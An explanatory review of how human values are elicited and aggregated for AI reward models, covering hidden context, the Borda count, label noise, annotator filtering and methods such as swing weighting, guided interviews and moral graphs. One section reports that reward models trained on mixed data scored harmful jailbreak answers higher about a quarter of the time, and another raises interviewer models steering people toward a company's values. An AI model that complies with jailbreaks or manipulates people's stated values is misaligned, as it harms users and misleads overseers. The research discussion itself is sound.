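Importance is measured against the person's own average, and relevance is 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose someone asks whether to take a risky job abroad. Tradition has an importance of 1.2 for this person, security 0.8 and excitement 0.6. If tradition is irrelevant to the job and the other two are fully relevant, the scores are 0, 0.8 and 0.6. The model would then receive security and excitement but not tradition, which the person values most.

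Giving the model only selected values worked better than giving it the whole profile. The rank correlation between the person's priorities and the values expressed in the advice was 0.37 with selected values, 0.29 with the full profile and 0.13 with no information about the person. Part of the improvement came from also telling the model which relevant values the person cared less about. An AI model scored the advice, but human readers also rated the selected values as slightly more prominent than in ordinary answers, by 0.19 points on a six-point scale.

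Advice matched the value profile least well for people who put power, status or achievement first, whichever method the researchers used. The researchers suspect that models' default advice leans towards caution and concern for others, which conflicts with these priorities, but they didn't test this directly. If they are right, a user who says plainly that status matters most in choosing a job could still get advice about work-life balance, and might wrongly conclude that the instruction was unclear.

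The scoring rule also assumes that a person ranks their values in the same order from one request to the next, but Yao and colleagues' participants did not. To advise people like them, an assistant would need to know which values a request involves and how the person ranks those values on that subject.

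## What happens to models trained on these answers?

Developers rarely know how each user ranks values on each subject. The reward model still has to score every answer, even when the people whose choices trained it never decided which value came first. Its scores imply a priority, which the assistant learns when it is trained on them.

### How a model learns a priority nobody stated

In a hypothetical example, an annotator compares two of the earlier replies to someone who has lost a job: X, which explains unemployment benefits, and Y, which offers comfort. The annotator reads "helpful" as informative 60% of the time and slightly prefers X, valuing it at 1 and Y at 0. The other 40% of the time, they read it as comforting and strongly prefer Y, valuing it at 5 and X at 0.

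average value of X = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

average value of Y = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.0

Y has a much higher average value, but the form records only which reply won, so X wins 60 comparisons in 100. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a lead for X of ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. Training then pushes the assistant towards explaining benefits, although the annotator never said that information mattered more than comfort. Collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise.

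*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this kind of missing information hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects a person's judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the person is, their mood or how they read the instructions. In the paper's example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from mostly well-off students. These students slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the assistant mentions it less, which harms the few students who need the grant far more than it benefits the others.

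### What the scores add up

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained in the usual way ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other answers. The proof assumes a fixed set of answers, unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. It also assumes a small penalty on extreme scores, which guarantees that training has a single best solution.

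With two answers, the Borda count picks the one that wins more often, but with three it may not. Suppose the developer adds reply Z, a clumsier attempt at comfort. The annotator ranks the replies X, Y, Z when looking for information and Y, Z, X when looking for comfort.

| Reply | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
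| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Y now scores highest, although X still beats it in 60% of direct comparisons and the annotator's preferences haven't changed. The priority the model learns therefore depends partly on which other answers were in the pool.

Real training doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions exactly, because data are limited, developers don't choose pairs uniformly at random, and a reward model also generalises from similar requests. The theorem is therefore a better guide to the kind of error to expect than to any particular score. In a small simulation, the learned scores still followed the Borda count closely and differed from the average values.

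A better algorithm can't solve the problem using choices alone. If Y had been worth only 0.5 on the comforting occasions, its average would have been 0.2, and X would have had the higher average. X would still have won 60 times in 100. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons with hidden context, no matter how many comparisons it has.

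Average value isn't always the right target either. When the hidden context is a person's identity, averaging requires comparing how strongly different people feel, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% and the 40% were two groups of annotators, the larger group could make X rank first again by pretending to prefer Z to Y.

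### Two sets of instructions and one score

Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for hidden context in the dataset Anthropic published in 2022. Annotators judged about half of its comparisons by which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was more harmless. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer.

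| Training data | Scored the harmful answer to a jailbreak higher | Agreed with annotators about which answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model preferred the harmful answer about a quarter of the time. No annotator had said how much help should make up for a given amount of harm, so the model's balance between the two came from mixing the two kinds of comparison. The researchers didn't train an assistant on these scores, but an assistant trained to score highly would have been rewarded for complying with some jailbreaks.

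This dataset at least recorded which question each annotator answered, so a developer could separate the two halves. When annotators interpret a single instruction differently, as with "helpful", there is usually no record of which interpretation each one used.

### Reversing labels on purpose

Other errors, such as clicking the wrong button, have nothing to do with interpretation. To test how much wrong labels matter, Wu took 160,800 comparisons from the same Anthropic dataset and reversed the labels on a random share of them. Wu then trained two types of reward model on the result, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The main measure was the reward margin, which is how much higher the model scores the preferred answer than the rejected one, on average, in comparisons held back from training.

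Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the margin for the smaller model, and reversing about 33% halved it for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of held-back pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher, fell only slightly. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. Wu concludes that the usual accuracy check would not detect the damage.

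The Bradley–Terry model would predict much of this. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2.2 between their scores. If a fifth of the labels are reversed at random, A will win 74% of the time and the gap will shrink to about 1.0, but A will still be ahead. Accuracy holds up because the order mostly stays the same, and a developer choosing between two answers mainly needs the order. But with 30% of labels reversed, the smaller model picked a different winner from the uncorrupted model in 20% of pairs.

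Wu also tested whether corrupted reward models could still pick out good answers. A language model generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and Wu took the answer each reward model scored highest and scored it with the uncorrupted model. The benefit of choosing this way shrank as corruption rose, and disappeared when half the labels were reversed. The corrupted models' own scores still rose as the number of answers grew, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement. The model trained with half the labels reversed at random also tended to score longer answers higher, so a preference for length can apparently emerge even when the labels contain no preferences.

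Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This is worrying for questions about values, because people waver most when the options are close. But Wu reversed every pair in the close group, which teaches a model the opposite of what people preferred. People who waver reverse only some of these pairs, and even if they chose at random, their labels would tend to cancel out rather than teach the model the wrong preference.

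Wu's crowdworkers missed swaps made after they had recorded their choices, so those misses don't justify assuming error rates this high in real data. Wu is also concerned because Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own annotators only about 63% of the time, and infers that 10% to 15% of the original labels were already noise, before any deliberate reversals. But two people can prefer different answers without either making a mistake, so disagreement is a poor measure of error. The kidney studies measured how consistent people were with themselves, which would be a better guide, but nobody knows whether judgements of AI answers are as steady. Wu notes that companies use much larger reward models, which may tolerate more errors.

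### Filtering out inconsistent people

Developers might prefer to remove unreliable annotators before training. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering highly inconsistent annotators out of the *PluriHarms* harm ratings flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100.

Their detailed results suggest smaller effects. The researchers split the annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half, repeatedly drew five people at a time, and counted a request as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with draws from all the annotators, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests (about 11%) when they used only the consistent half, and for 11 when they used only the inconsistent half. The 18.6% seems to come from adding these two counts. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves' averages,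 so dropping the inconsistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much. Verdicts would probably also change less often in a dataset with fewer borderline requests, since a small shift in ratings can change the majority on those.

Filtering still shifts the ratings towards greater harm, because the consistent annotators rated requests as more harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable judgements are biased towards permissiveness. Another possible explanation is that people who rate nearly everything as very harmful look consistent because their ratings have little room to vary.

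Whether that explanation works depends on how the researchers measured inconsistency. For each annotator, they took the ratings of at least five different requests on one theme, such as self-harm, rather than repeated ratings of the same request. They calculated the variance of these ratings, a measure of spread, and divided it by the variance expected from the same number of requests drawn at random from everything that person had rated. A result near 1 means that the ratings within a theme vary as much as a random selection would, which the researchers treat as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

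The division defeats the simplest version of the rival explanation. Someone who rates every request between 90 and 100 has a small variance within each theme but an equally small one overall, so the result is still about 1. But the measure does reward people who judge by topic. Suppose two annotators both have an overall variance of 800, and rate five requests about self-harm that range from mild to serious:

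| Annotator | Ratings | Variance | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each request | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 800 | 1.00 |
| Judges the topic | 90, 95, 95, 100, 100 | 14 | 0.02 |

The first annotator may have read every request carefully but looks no better than random. The second looks very consistent and also has a much higher average rating for the theme. If many people judge by topic, that could produce the link between consistency and high harm ratings even if no one answers at random.

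The design of *PluriHarms* makes this a serious possibility. Its makers had an AI model write versions of each starting request at 11 levels of harm, then selected the final 150 from across the range. A discerning annotator should therefore give varied ratings within a theme. Researchers could compare the explanations by checking which half's ratings follow the intended harm levels more closely. Until someone does, a developer who filters by this measure may make an assistant more cautious while believing they have only removed noise. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

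### Does knowing the person help?

Another option is to keep everyone's ratings and give the model information about each person, so that its predictions can differ from person to person. Chen and colleagues tested this on the PRISM ratings. Their baseline was a pooled model, trained on many people's ratings with no personal information, which correctly predicted which of two answers a participant had rated higher in 65.8% of pairs.

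| Change to the model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add stated priorities, linked to text features | −0.23 |
| Add stated priorities, linked to how others perceived each AI model | +0.02 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Add weights learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| Add written feedback from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
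| Use a stronger pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

Written feedback, the most helpful kind of personal information, added 0.13 points. Even that gain could be due to chance, because the 95% interval ran from 0.02 to 0.24 and the researchers made 12 comparisons without correcting for how many they made. A better pooled model added 1.11 points, a much more certain gain, with an interval from 0.73 to 1.52.

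People can still want different things. Chen and colleagues estimated that the average participant's weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If those weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers, other things being equal. A model trained on everyone's pooled ratings would learn to give those people longer answers, and PRISM has too few ratings per person to identify them.

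*PluriHarms* collected 150 ratings from each person and found that personalisation significantly improved predictions of how harmful people would find a request. More data per person probably explains part of the difference, though judging the harm of a request is also a different task from rating an answer.

Accuracy, like pairwise choices, also ignores how much the person cares about the difference, because it counts every pair equally. In Chen and colleagues' study, weights learned from a person's other ratings slightly improved predictions of the scores that person gave, but not of the order. Personal information may therefore help a little more than the table suggests.

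### When averaging is enough

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the reply that current methods work well enough, because errors average out over many judgements and better statistical models can handle the rest. Some practical evidence supports this. When PRISM participants returned two years later, they chose the model trained on everyone's ratings more often than the standard one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the usual training ranks answers by their average value if the variation around that average is independent and follows the same pattern for every answer, with mild conditions on its shape. If each annotator independently has a 60% chance of picking the better answer, a majority of 101 annotators will pick it about 98% of the time. Misclicks and lapses of attention should therefore do little harm to the ranking in a large dataset.

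The job-loss example violates the condition because the comforting reply's value varies between 0 and 5, while the informative reply's varies only between 0 and 1. The condition also fails if annotators tend to pick the longer answer when they are unsure. Adding more annotators with that habit would only strengthen the model's bias toward longer answers.

Better statistical models can cope with some of this by estimating how reliable each annotator is, or how much the ratings of each item vary. Ghafouri and colleagues object that non-attitudes, constructed preferences and genuine preferences need different treatment, which extra parameters in one noise model can't provide. This seems too strong for non-attitudes, since a model can learn how erratic ratings of greetings are and give them little weight without determining whether anyone had a view. The objection is more convincing when different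 causes produce the same data, as with the two versions of the 60–40 split.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. The range should be wide when hidden context matters, as when an answer is helpful but dangerous. They trained the model on the combined Anthropic data, without labels for which question each annotator had answered, and judged each answer by the bottom of its range. The best version scored the harmful answer higher on 13.4% of jailbreaks, compared with 25.1% for a model trained the ordinary way. Its accuracy on helpfulness was only slightly lower, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%.

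Judging answers by their worst plausible score is itself a priority, chosen by the developer. The rule makes sense for dangerous requests, but when people merely differ about humour or style, it could favour bland answers that nobody dislikes or particularly wants.

### Whose judgement should the model learn?

The harm an unstated priority does also depends on why developers consult annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles. Under extension, annotators apply developers' judgement to cases developers have no time for. Under evidence, they help developers learn something, such as a fact or what a community thinks. Under authority, they are entitled to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public, even if developers disagree.

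| Role | Example | What a 60–40 split suggests | Dropping people who disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | Some annotators have misjudged what the developer wants | Makes sense |
| Evidence about facts | Is this dose of medication correct? | Some annotators are wrong | Makes sense if they know less |
| Evidence about a community | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a popular song? | The community is divided | Distorts the answer |
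| Authority | Should the assistant take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | The representatives are divided and need a fair way to decide | Takes away their say |

An annotator who switches between two meanings of "helpful" causes the least trouble when the developer wants annotators to apply the developer's values. The developer can then specify which meaning it intended and treat answers based on the other as mistakes. Annotators hardly need to be able to explain their own values, because the developer isn't trying to learn them. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT, and its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

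The problem is more serious if the developer wants evidence of what a community values, because a 60–40 split might reflect different readings of the question rather than different values. Filtering out the more lenient harm raters would also misrepresent public opinion, unless their ratings were noise.

If the annotators' answers are treated as having authority, then the annotators have decided that information outranks comfort without knowing that this was the question. The failure to count strength of feeling looks less like a flaw, though, since elections also give equal votes to people who care a little and people who care a lot. Few groups of annotators could claim this authority anyway. The paper argues that they would have to be a random or representative sample of the public, and that the developer would probably have to agree to be bound by their decisions. A company that says its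 model reflects the public's values but removes annotators who disagree with its staff keeps control while appearing to share responsibility.

Annotators often can't tell which role they have. InstructGPT's instructions asked them to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which could mean by the company's standards, their own or the community's. The paper suggests that annotators may be unable even to describe this dilemma, and that the resulting mix of standards may partly explain why they so often disagree.

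The paper recommends that developers separate qualities such as style, accuracy and offensiveness, and choose annotators, instructions and ways of combining answers to suit each one. Developers would still have to decide how much each quality counts when two conflict. In the combined Anthropic data, that weighting was a by-product of how many comparisons of each kind were included. The paper treats the weighting as a separate question, which developers could settle themselves, investigate or hand over to representatives of the public.

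## What helps people state their values more clearly?

Developers who want the public to decide how much each quality counts still need to ask in a way people can answer. They can compare methods by checking whether people give much the same answers when asked again, whether those answers predict their later choices, and whether people still agree with their answers once they see what follows from them.

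A method can pass one of the three tests (stability, prediction and agreement) and fail the others. Someone who rates every value 100 out of 100 will probably do so again next month, but those ratings don't predict their choices. A record of past choices may predict that a person will pick the longer answer, though the person might be embarrassed to learn this. The choice blindness experiments showed that a person's agreement alone is also weak evidence. Researchers have usually checked only one or two of the three.

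### Weighing improvements

Asking people directly how important a quality is leaves out how much that quality varies among the options. Swing weighting, a method from decision analysis, includes that range in the question. Suppose a developer wants to know how someone would weigh accuracy, warmth and length in replies to people starting a new medicine. The developer first writes down the worst and best level of each quality among the replies under consideration. The person then imagines a reply with the worst level of all three and says which quality they would move to its best level if they could improve only one. That improvement gets 100 points, and the person scores the other two improvements relative to it.

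| Quality | Worst | Best | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Curt | Sympathetic | 100 | 0.5 |
| Length | 400 words | 100 words | 60 | 0.3 |
| Accuracy | Wrong about the pill's colour | No errors | 40 | 0.2 |

The weights are the points divided by their total, 200. If the worst error were a dangerous dose, the same person might give accuracy 100 points, warmth 20 and length 5, which would raise the weight on accuracy to 0.8 even though the person's values had not changed. In Fischer's experiments, weights followed such changes in range much better with this method than with direct ratings, but still not fully.

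The person can also test the weights by comparing replies that score the same. In the table, a sympathetic 400-word reply that gets the colour wrong and a curt 100-word reply without errors both score 0.5. The developer can show the person both replies. If one seems clearly better, the person should reconsider the points.

Swing weighting doesn't settle what "warmth" means, and it assumes that enough of one quality can make up for any lack of another. Someone who thinks no amount of sympathy excuses a dangerous dose needs a way to set a limit as well as a weight.

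### Asking why, and asking how

Value interviews can also help whoever writes the list of qualities decide what belongs on it. In laddering, an interviewer starts from a concrete preference and keeps asking why it matters. A crowdworker might prefer a reply to a grieving user because it doesn't open with condolences. Asked why that matters, the worker might say that stock condolences sound automatic. Asked why that is bad, they might say that someone in mourning should feel that their message was read properly. These answers lead from a feature of the text to something like respect. Another worker might make the same choice but give answers that lead to efficiency.

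Arzberger and colleagues, citing a 2012 paper by Pommeranz and colleagues, note that such interviews are harder to scale up than rankings and harder for a machine to read. Language models have reduced both difficulties since then. Asking people "why" is still a problem, because it encourages them to give the kind of plausible story that Nisbett and Wilson warned about.

*A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) tested an interview that never asks why. The researchers repeated the choice blindness experiment with 30 management and engineering students, who each made 15 choices between photographs of faces. They secretly swapped three of each student's chosen photographs. For two of the swaps, the student looked at the photograph straight away and explained the choice. For the third, the student received it face down and turned it over only after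 an interview of 17 to 45 minutes.

The interviewer first asked the student to return to the moment when the two faces appeared and to hear the question again. Once the student seemed to be reliving that moment, the interviewer asked what happened first, what happened next, and how the student had gone about looking. If the student started speaking generally, the interviewer brought the conversation back to this one choice. The interviewer could ask about a feature the student had already mentioned, such as the eyes, but never suggested one.

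Students detected 80% of the swaps after an interview and 33% without one. Both figures include students who spoke up only at the end, some of them after the researchers had revealed the trick. Students detected 32% of the swaps immediately with an interview and 10% without one.

The interview seems to have helped people remember which face they chose, but it may not have helped them know why they chose it. Someone who has spent half an hour picturing a face is likely to notice when they are shown a different one, even if they made up everything they said about the decision. A fairer comparison would have had other students spend the same time recalling the photographs without describing how they chose. The interviewer also knew about the swaps, although the researchers checked that the questions didn't reveal them. *Neurophenomenology revisited* describes a stricter design, in which the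 interviewer hasn't seen what the participant saw.

Developers could use questions from the interview without running all of it. "What did you notice first?" and "When did you know which one you preferred?" take a minute to answer and don't require people to theorize about their choices. The short version may work less well, though, because according to *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, people are very bad at describing their inner experience at first and need a lot of coaching.

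### Pointing to the passage

A more modest request is for workers to point to what persuaded them. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. In one version of the task, workers gave only a judgement, while in another they also pasted in two or three sentences from the page to support it.

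Individual judgements matched the expert verdict 65% of the time when workers weren't asked for an excerpt and 80% of the time when they were. Agreement between workers, corrected for chance, rose from 0.61 to 0.79. The researchers ignored the excerpts when they calculated these figures, so asking for them seems to have been enough to improve the judgements. It also added little time, as workers who had done at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues) also reports more reliable judgements on this kind of task.

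Unlike relevance, kindness has no expert standard to check judgments against. If workers who had to quote a passage agreed more about which reply was kinder, they might have read more carefully, or they might all have settled on whatever was easiest to quote. Still, quoting a sentence is probably less risky than writing an argument, which can change the preference it is meant to explain.

Two refinements that improved relevance judgements could do harm when people judge values. The first dropped judgements whose excerpts overlapped little with other workers' excerpts, which raised the accuracy of five workers' combined verdict from 92% to 96%. On a question about offensiveness, the same filter could remove the only person who noticed an insult. The second showed reviewers a first worker's judgement and excerpt. They corrected 82% of the errors and agreed with one another almost perfectly.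 Reviewers of a moral judgement might agree just as closely because they all started from the same verdict.

People who mark a passage also need to say whether it counts for or against the value they are judging. The worker who marked "exclusive" in the beauty advertisement would have been much easier to understand if the form had asked whether the word made the text more or less fair.

### Letting a model ask the questions

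Language models can question thousands of people at once and follow up on what each one says. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people in three ways, an approach they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). The model invented cases for people to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open ones. The 388 participants each spent five minutes on one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, which email addresses a website should accept, or when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. For comparison, some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. GPT-4 then used the conversation or the paragraph to predict each person's answers to new cases.

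The conversations usually led to better predictions than the paragraphs. On the bread question, they led to better predictions than having no information about the person, but the researchers couldn't establish that they were more useful than the paragraphs. With only 20 to 30 people per method, the researchers could easily have missed a small advantage. People found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so.

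One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Someone's rule about honesty could have a similar gap, and a well-chosen example would reveal it faster than asking them again to define honesty.

Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, but the 2026 test with a simulated shopper showed that they don't automatically ask about the right things. Li and colleagues also tried replacing their participants with GPT-4 playing invented characters. This worked well for articles and email addresses but not for moral questions, which is a reason to test value interviews on real people.

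Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, added a step in which the model suggests what a person seems to care about. In their first study, 21 people from a Canadian university considered what it means for a computer-controlled farmer to behave respectfully while picking apples near other farmers' orchards. The dialogue went like this:

1. The system showed a few varied scenes, and the person said whether each was respectful and why.
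2. It suggested which features the person might be using, and others they could consider.
3. The person said which of these mattered, and could go through the scenes again if their view had changed.
4. The system found a new scene that it was very unsure about and asked the person to judge it.
5. It used the whole conversation to judge further scenes as that person would.

The result is a reward model for one person. Its accuracy on that person's own labels averaged 68%, compared with 59% for a version that had examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue. Guessing would give 50%. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas facing a self-driving car, and accuracy was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it.

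Labeling examples sometimes worked better than dialogue. A small conventional model trained on 30 of a person's labels reached 79% on the car dilemmas. Participants took about 12 minutes to label 50 dilemmas, so 30 would take about seven, compared with 18 for the dialogue. On respect, however, 30 labels gave only 59%. The conventional model received each car dilemma as a list of 26 facts, which probably made people's rules easier to learn than from a farmer's movements in the respect task. The dialogue used GPT-3.5, and a current language model might well close the gap on the car dilemmas.

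The dialogues also showed how each person judged respect. Participants used 12 different features, and only one pair used exactly the same set. One participant looked only at whether farmers stayed in their own orchards. A developer who had collected only labels would have seen the disagreement without knowing that people meant different things by respect.

### Which value is wiser?

A developer who has profiles of individual people's values still has to decide how a shared assistant should behave. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose a moral graph, a map of which values people consider wiser than others in particular situations. They tried it with a sample of 500 Americans that was representative of the country in age, sex and politics.

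Each participant picked one of three questions to an AI assistant, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot then asked what they would pay attention to when answering it. If they replied with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask what good the rule protects, when they had lived by it themselves, or whom they admired for doing so. It summed up their replies in a "values card", which they could edit. The cards show how people interpret the same word differently. One card for "honesty" might list the limits of one's evidence, and another, chances to speak from the heart when that feels risky.

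Participants next read three short stories by GPT-4, each about someone who moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. If most people who judged a story said yes, the graph gained an arrow between the two values. One arrow records that helping users articulate their own understanding is wiser than giving them a list of viewpoints. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Unlike a single slider, the graph can represent priorities that change with context, because each arrow applies only to a certain kind of situation, such as advising someone in distress.

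Almost all participants (97%) arrived at a card. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. They also rated the process higher than other participants rated an exercise in which people vote on one another's short statements.

These results measure whether participants endorsed the cards. The study didn't test whether a card predicts how its author would judge actual answers, or whether the same person would produce a similar card a month later. When participants chose which values would be wise to apply to their question, they picked cards written for other questions as often as cards written for their own, about 38% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values carry over to new situations. It could equally mean that the cards are agreeable enough to fit almost any question. Researchers could test this by giving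 some people a stranger's card and presenting it as their own.

The stories are a bigger worry, because the researchers designed them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could check this by having the model write each story in both directions and showing each version to half the participants. If majorities approved of both, the arrow would reflect the storytelling.

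OpenAI's 2026 CoVal study collected both people's criteria and their rankings of actual answers, so researchers can check whether a person's criteria predict their rankings. Combining this check with follow-up questions would give a better test than either alone.

### Cheap changes to ordinary forms

Most annotation projects can't interview everyone, but they can include a few checks. Ghafouri and colleagues describe four that compare a person's answers with one another. One tests whether the person takes a consistent position on different items about the same value, and the other three repeat the same content.

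| What the developer adds | What a changed answer may suggest |
|---|---|
| The same item in a later session | The person has no settled view |
| The same content in different words | The wording shaped the preference |
| The same options in a different order | The person took a shortcut, such as picking the first answer |

They accept that checking everything would be expensive and suggest repeating a small set of items, though how small is an open question. Developers can't easily avoid the cost by screening people beforehand, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues measured.

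Developers can learn more about the questions than about the workers by asking a few questions twice. Suppose 200 workers each answer the same ten questions twice. If one worker gives the same answer both times on eight of the ten, that worker's true rate of consistency could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. But if 80% of the workers give the same answer both times to one question, the true rate for that question is probably within six points of 80%. Developers could rewrite the questions that people answer inconsistently, or ask about them in more depth, without labelling anyone unreliable.

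Forms also need better ways for workers to express no preference. McDonnell and colleagues deliberately left out a neutral option so that unsure workers had to lean one way, which is reasonable when there is a right answer. For values, a form could let workers say that two answers are equally good, that each is better in a different way, that they don't know enough, or that they would rather not say. If these options take as many clicks as choosing a winner, tired workers have little reason to use them just to save effort. Versions of the Bradley–Terry model that allow ties have existed since the 1960s, but they would treat "better in different ways" as nearly equal, so developers should record that answer separately.

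Concrete questions can replace some of the abstract sliders. An answer to "Should the assistant mention side effects if the user hasn't asked?" gives a developer something to apply, and users can object if the result annoys them. The PRISM participants who asked for shorter answers did reward length somewhat less.

Instructions can be concrete without being long. McDonnell and colleagues found that detailed definitions frustrated workers and kept producing new borderline cases, so they switched to plain labels such as "probably relevant". They point out that Google's extremely detailed guidelines for search raters still contained the phrase "use your judgment" 22 times.

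### Does guidance create the values it finds?

Helping people work out what they value can also change their views. Several of Blair and colleagues' participants revised their idea of respect after the system suggested features they hadn't considered. Participants labelled the test scenes after this dialogue, so a model given the dialogue could predict the revised idea, while the version without reflection had no information about the change. Part of the improvement in accuracy may therefore have come from changing people's views.

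*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) supports the worry, reporting that explanations written by language models sway how plausible people rate answers to common-sense questions. People may be even easier to sway on values they have never had to defend. Even questions that don't suggest an answer have some effect. *The lived experience of remembering a 'good' interview*, which examines a method closely related to Petitmengin's, describes putting an experience into words as an intervention that re-enacts the experience rather than fully recovering it.

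Li and colleagues looked for such an effect and didn't find one. People who had talked to GPT-4 answered yes to the test questions about as often as people who had written a paragraph. This is reassuring, but individuals could have moved in opposite directions without changing the totals, and writing a paragraph is also a form of reflection.

The main reply is that reflection is part of having values. Klingefjord and colleagues, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, argue that people learn what matters to them over time, and that averaging their current values would discard this learning. If Fischhoff is right that people work out specific values from a few basic ones, their first answer may be less finished than later ones. Someone who changes their mind after hearing about a case they had overlooked has reasoned their way to the new answer, so it would be odd to treat the earlier one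 as their real view.

The case for reflection is good, but it doesn't justify every kind of guidance. Reminding a worker that some users are children supplies a relevant fact, whereas a story written to make one value look wiser pushes them towards a conclusion. Researchers could measure this push by having one group talk to a model that raises reasons for caution and another to a model that raises reasons for candour, then giving each group the reasons the other heard. If the groups' answers end up close together, people have probably weighed the reasons for themselves, but if they stay far apart, the reasons each group heard first largely determined its answers. Asking everyone again some weeks later, without a model, would show whether the change lasted.

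Whoever writes the interview guide can also influence the answers. If a company trains both the interviewer and the assistant, the interviewer could steer people toward the company's values, and the company could sincerely conclude that the public shares them.

### Time, privacy and discomfort

The methods differ greatly in how much they ask of people.

| Method | Time | What it puts on record |
|---|---|---|
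| Pasted excerpt | About 2 extra seconds per judgement for experienced workers | A passage from the text |
| Questions from GPT-4 | 5 minutes | Tastes and opinions |
| Moral graph | About 15 minutes | Moral views and sometimes personal stories |
| Reflective dialogue | 16 to 18 minutes | Reasons for judging particular examples |
| Guided recall | 17 to 45 minutes for one choice | A detailed account of a private decision |

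Li and colleagues paid an average of $12 an hour. At that rate, the extra time for a thousand excerpts would cost less than $7, and a thousand moral graph sessions would cost about $3,000. A thousand half-hour recall interviews would cost $6,000, not including pay for the interviewers, who need training.

Longer conversations also expose more about participants. Klingefjord and colleagues used a language model to pick out 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion, to see whether the values of people with relevant experience would rise in the graph. The most common of those values did. But anyone else with the transcripts could find the same people just as easily. The researchers also designed the graph so that an auditor can trace a winning value back to what individual participants said, which makes anonymity harder to protect. Li and colleagues warn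 that even a little information about someone can reveal characteristics they never mentioned.

Some questions are upsetting as well as intrusive, as some workers in the fairness study found. A chatbot that asks when someone last lived by a value may prompt a story that the person later regrets sharing. Workers should be able to skip such questions without losing pay. But the people who skip a question about abortion or racism may be those with the most experience of the subject, so the data could lose some of the knowledge the interviews were meant to capture.
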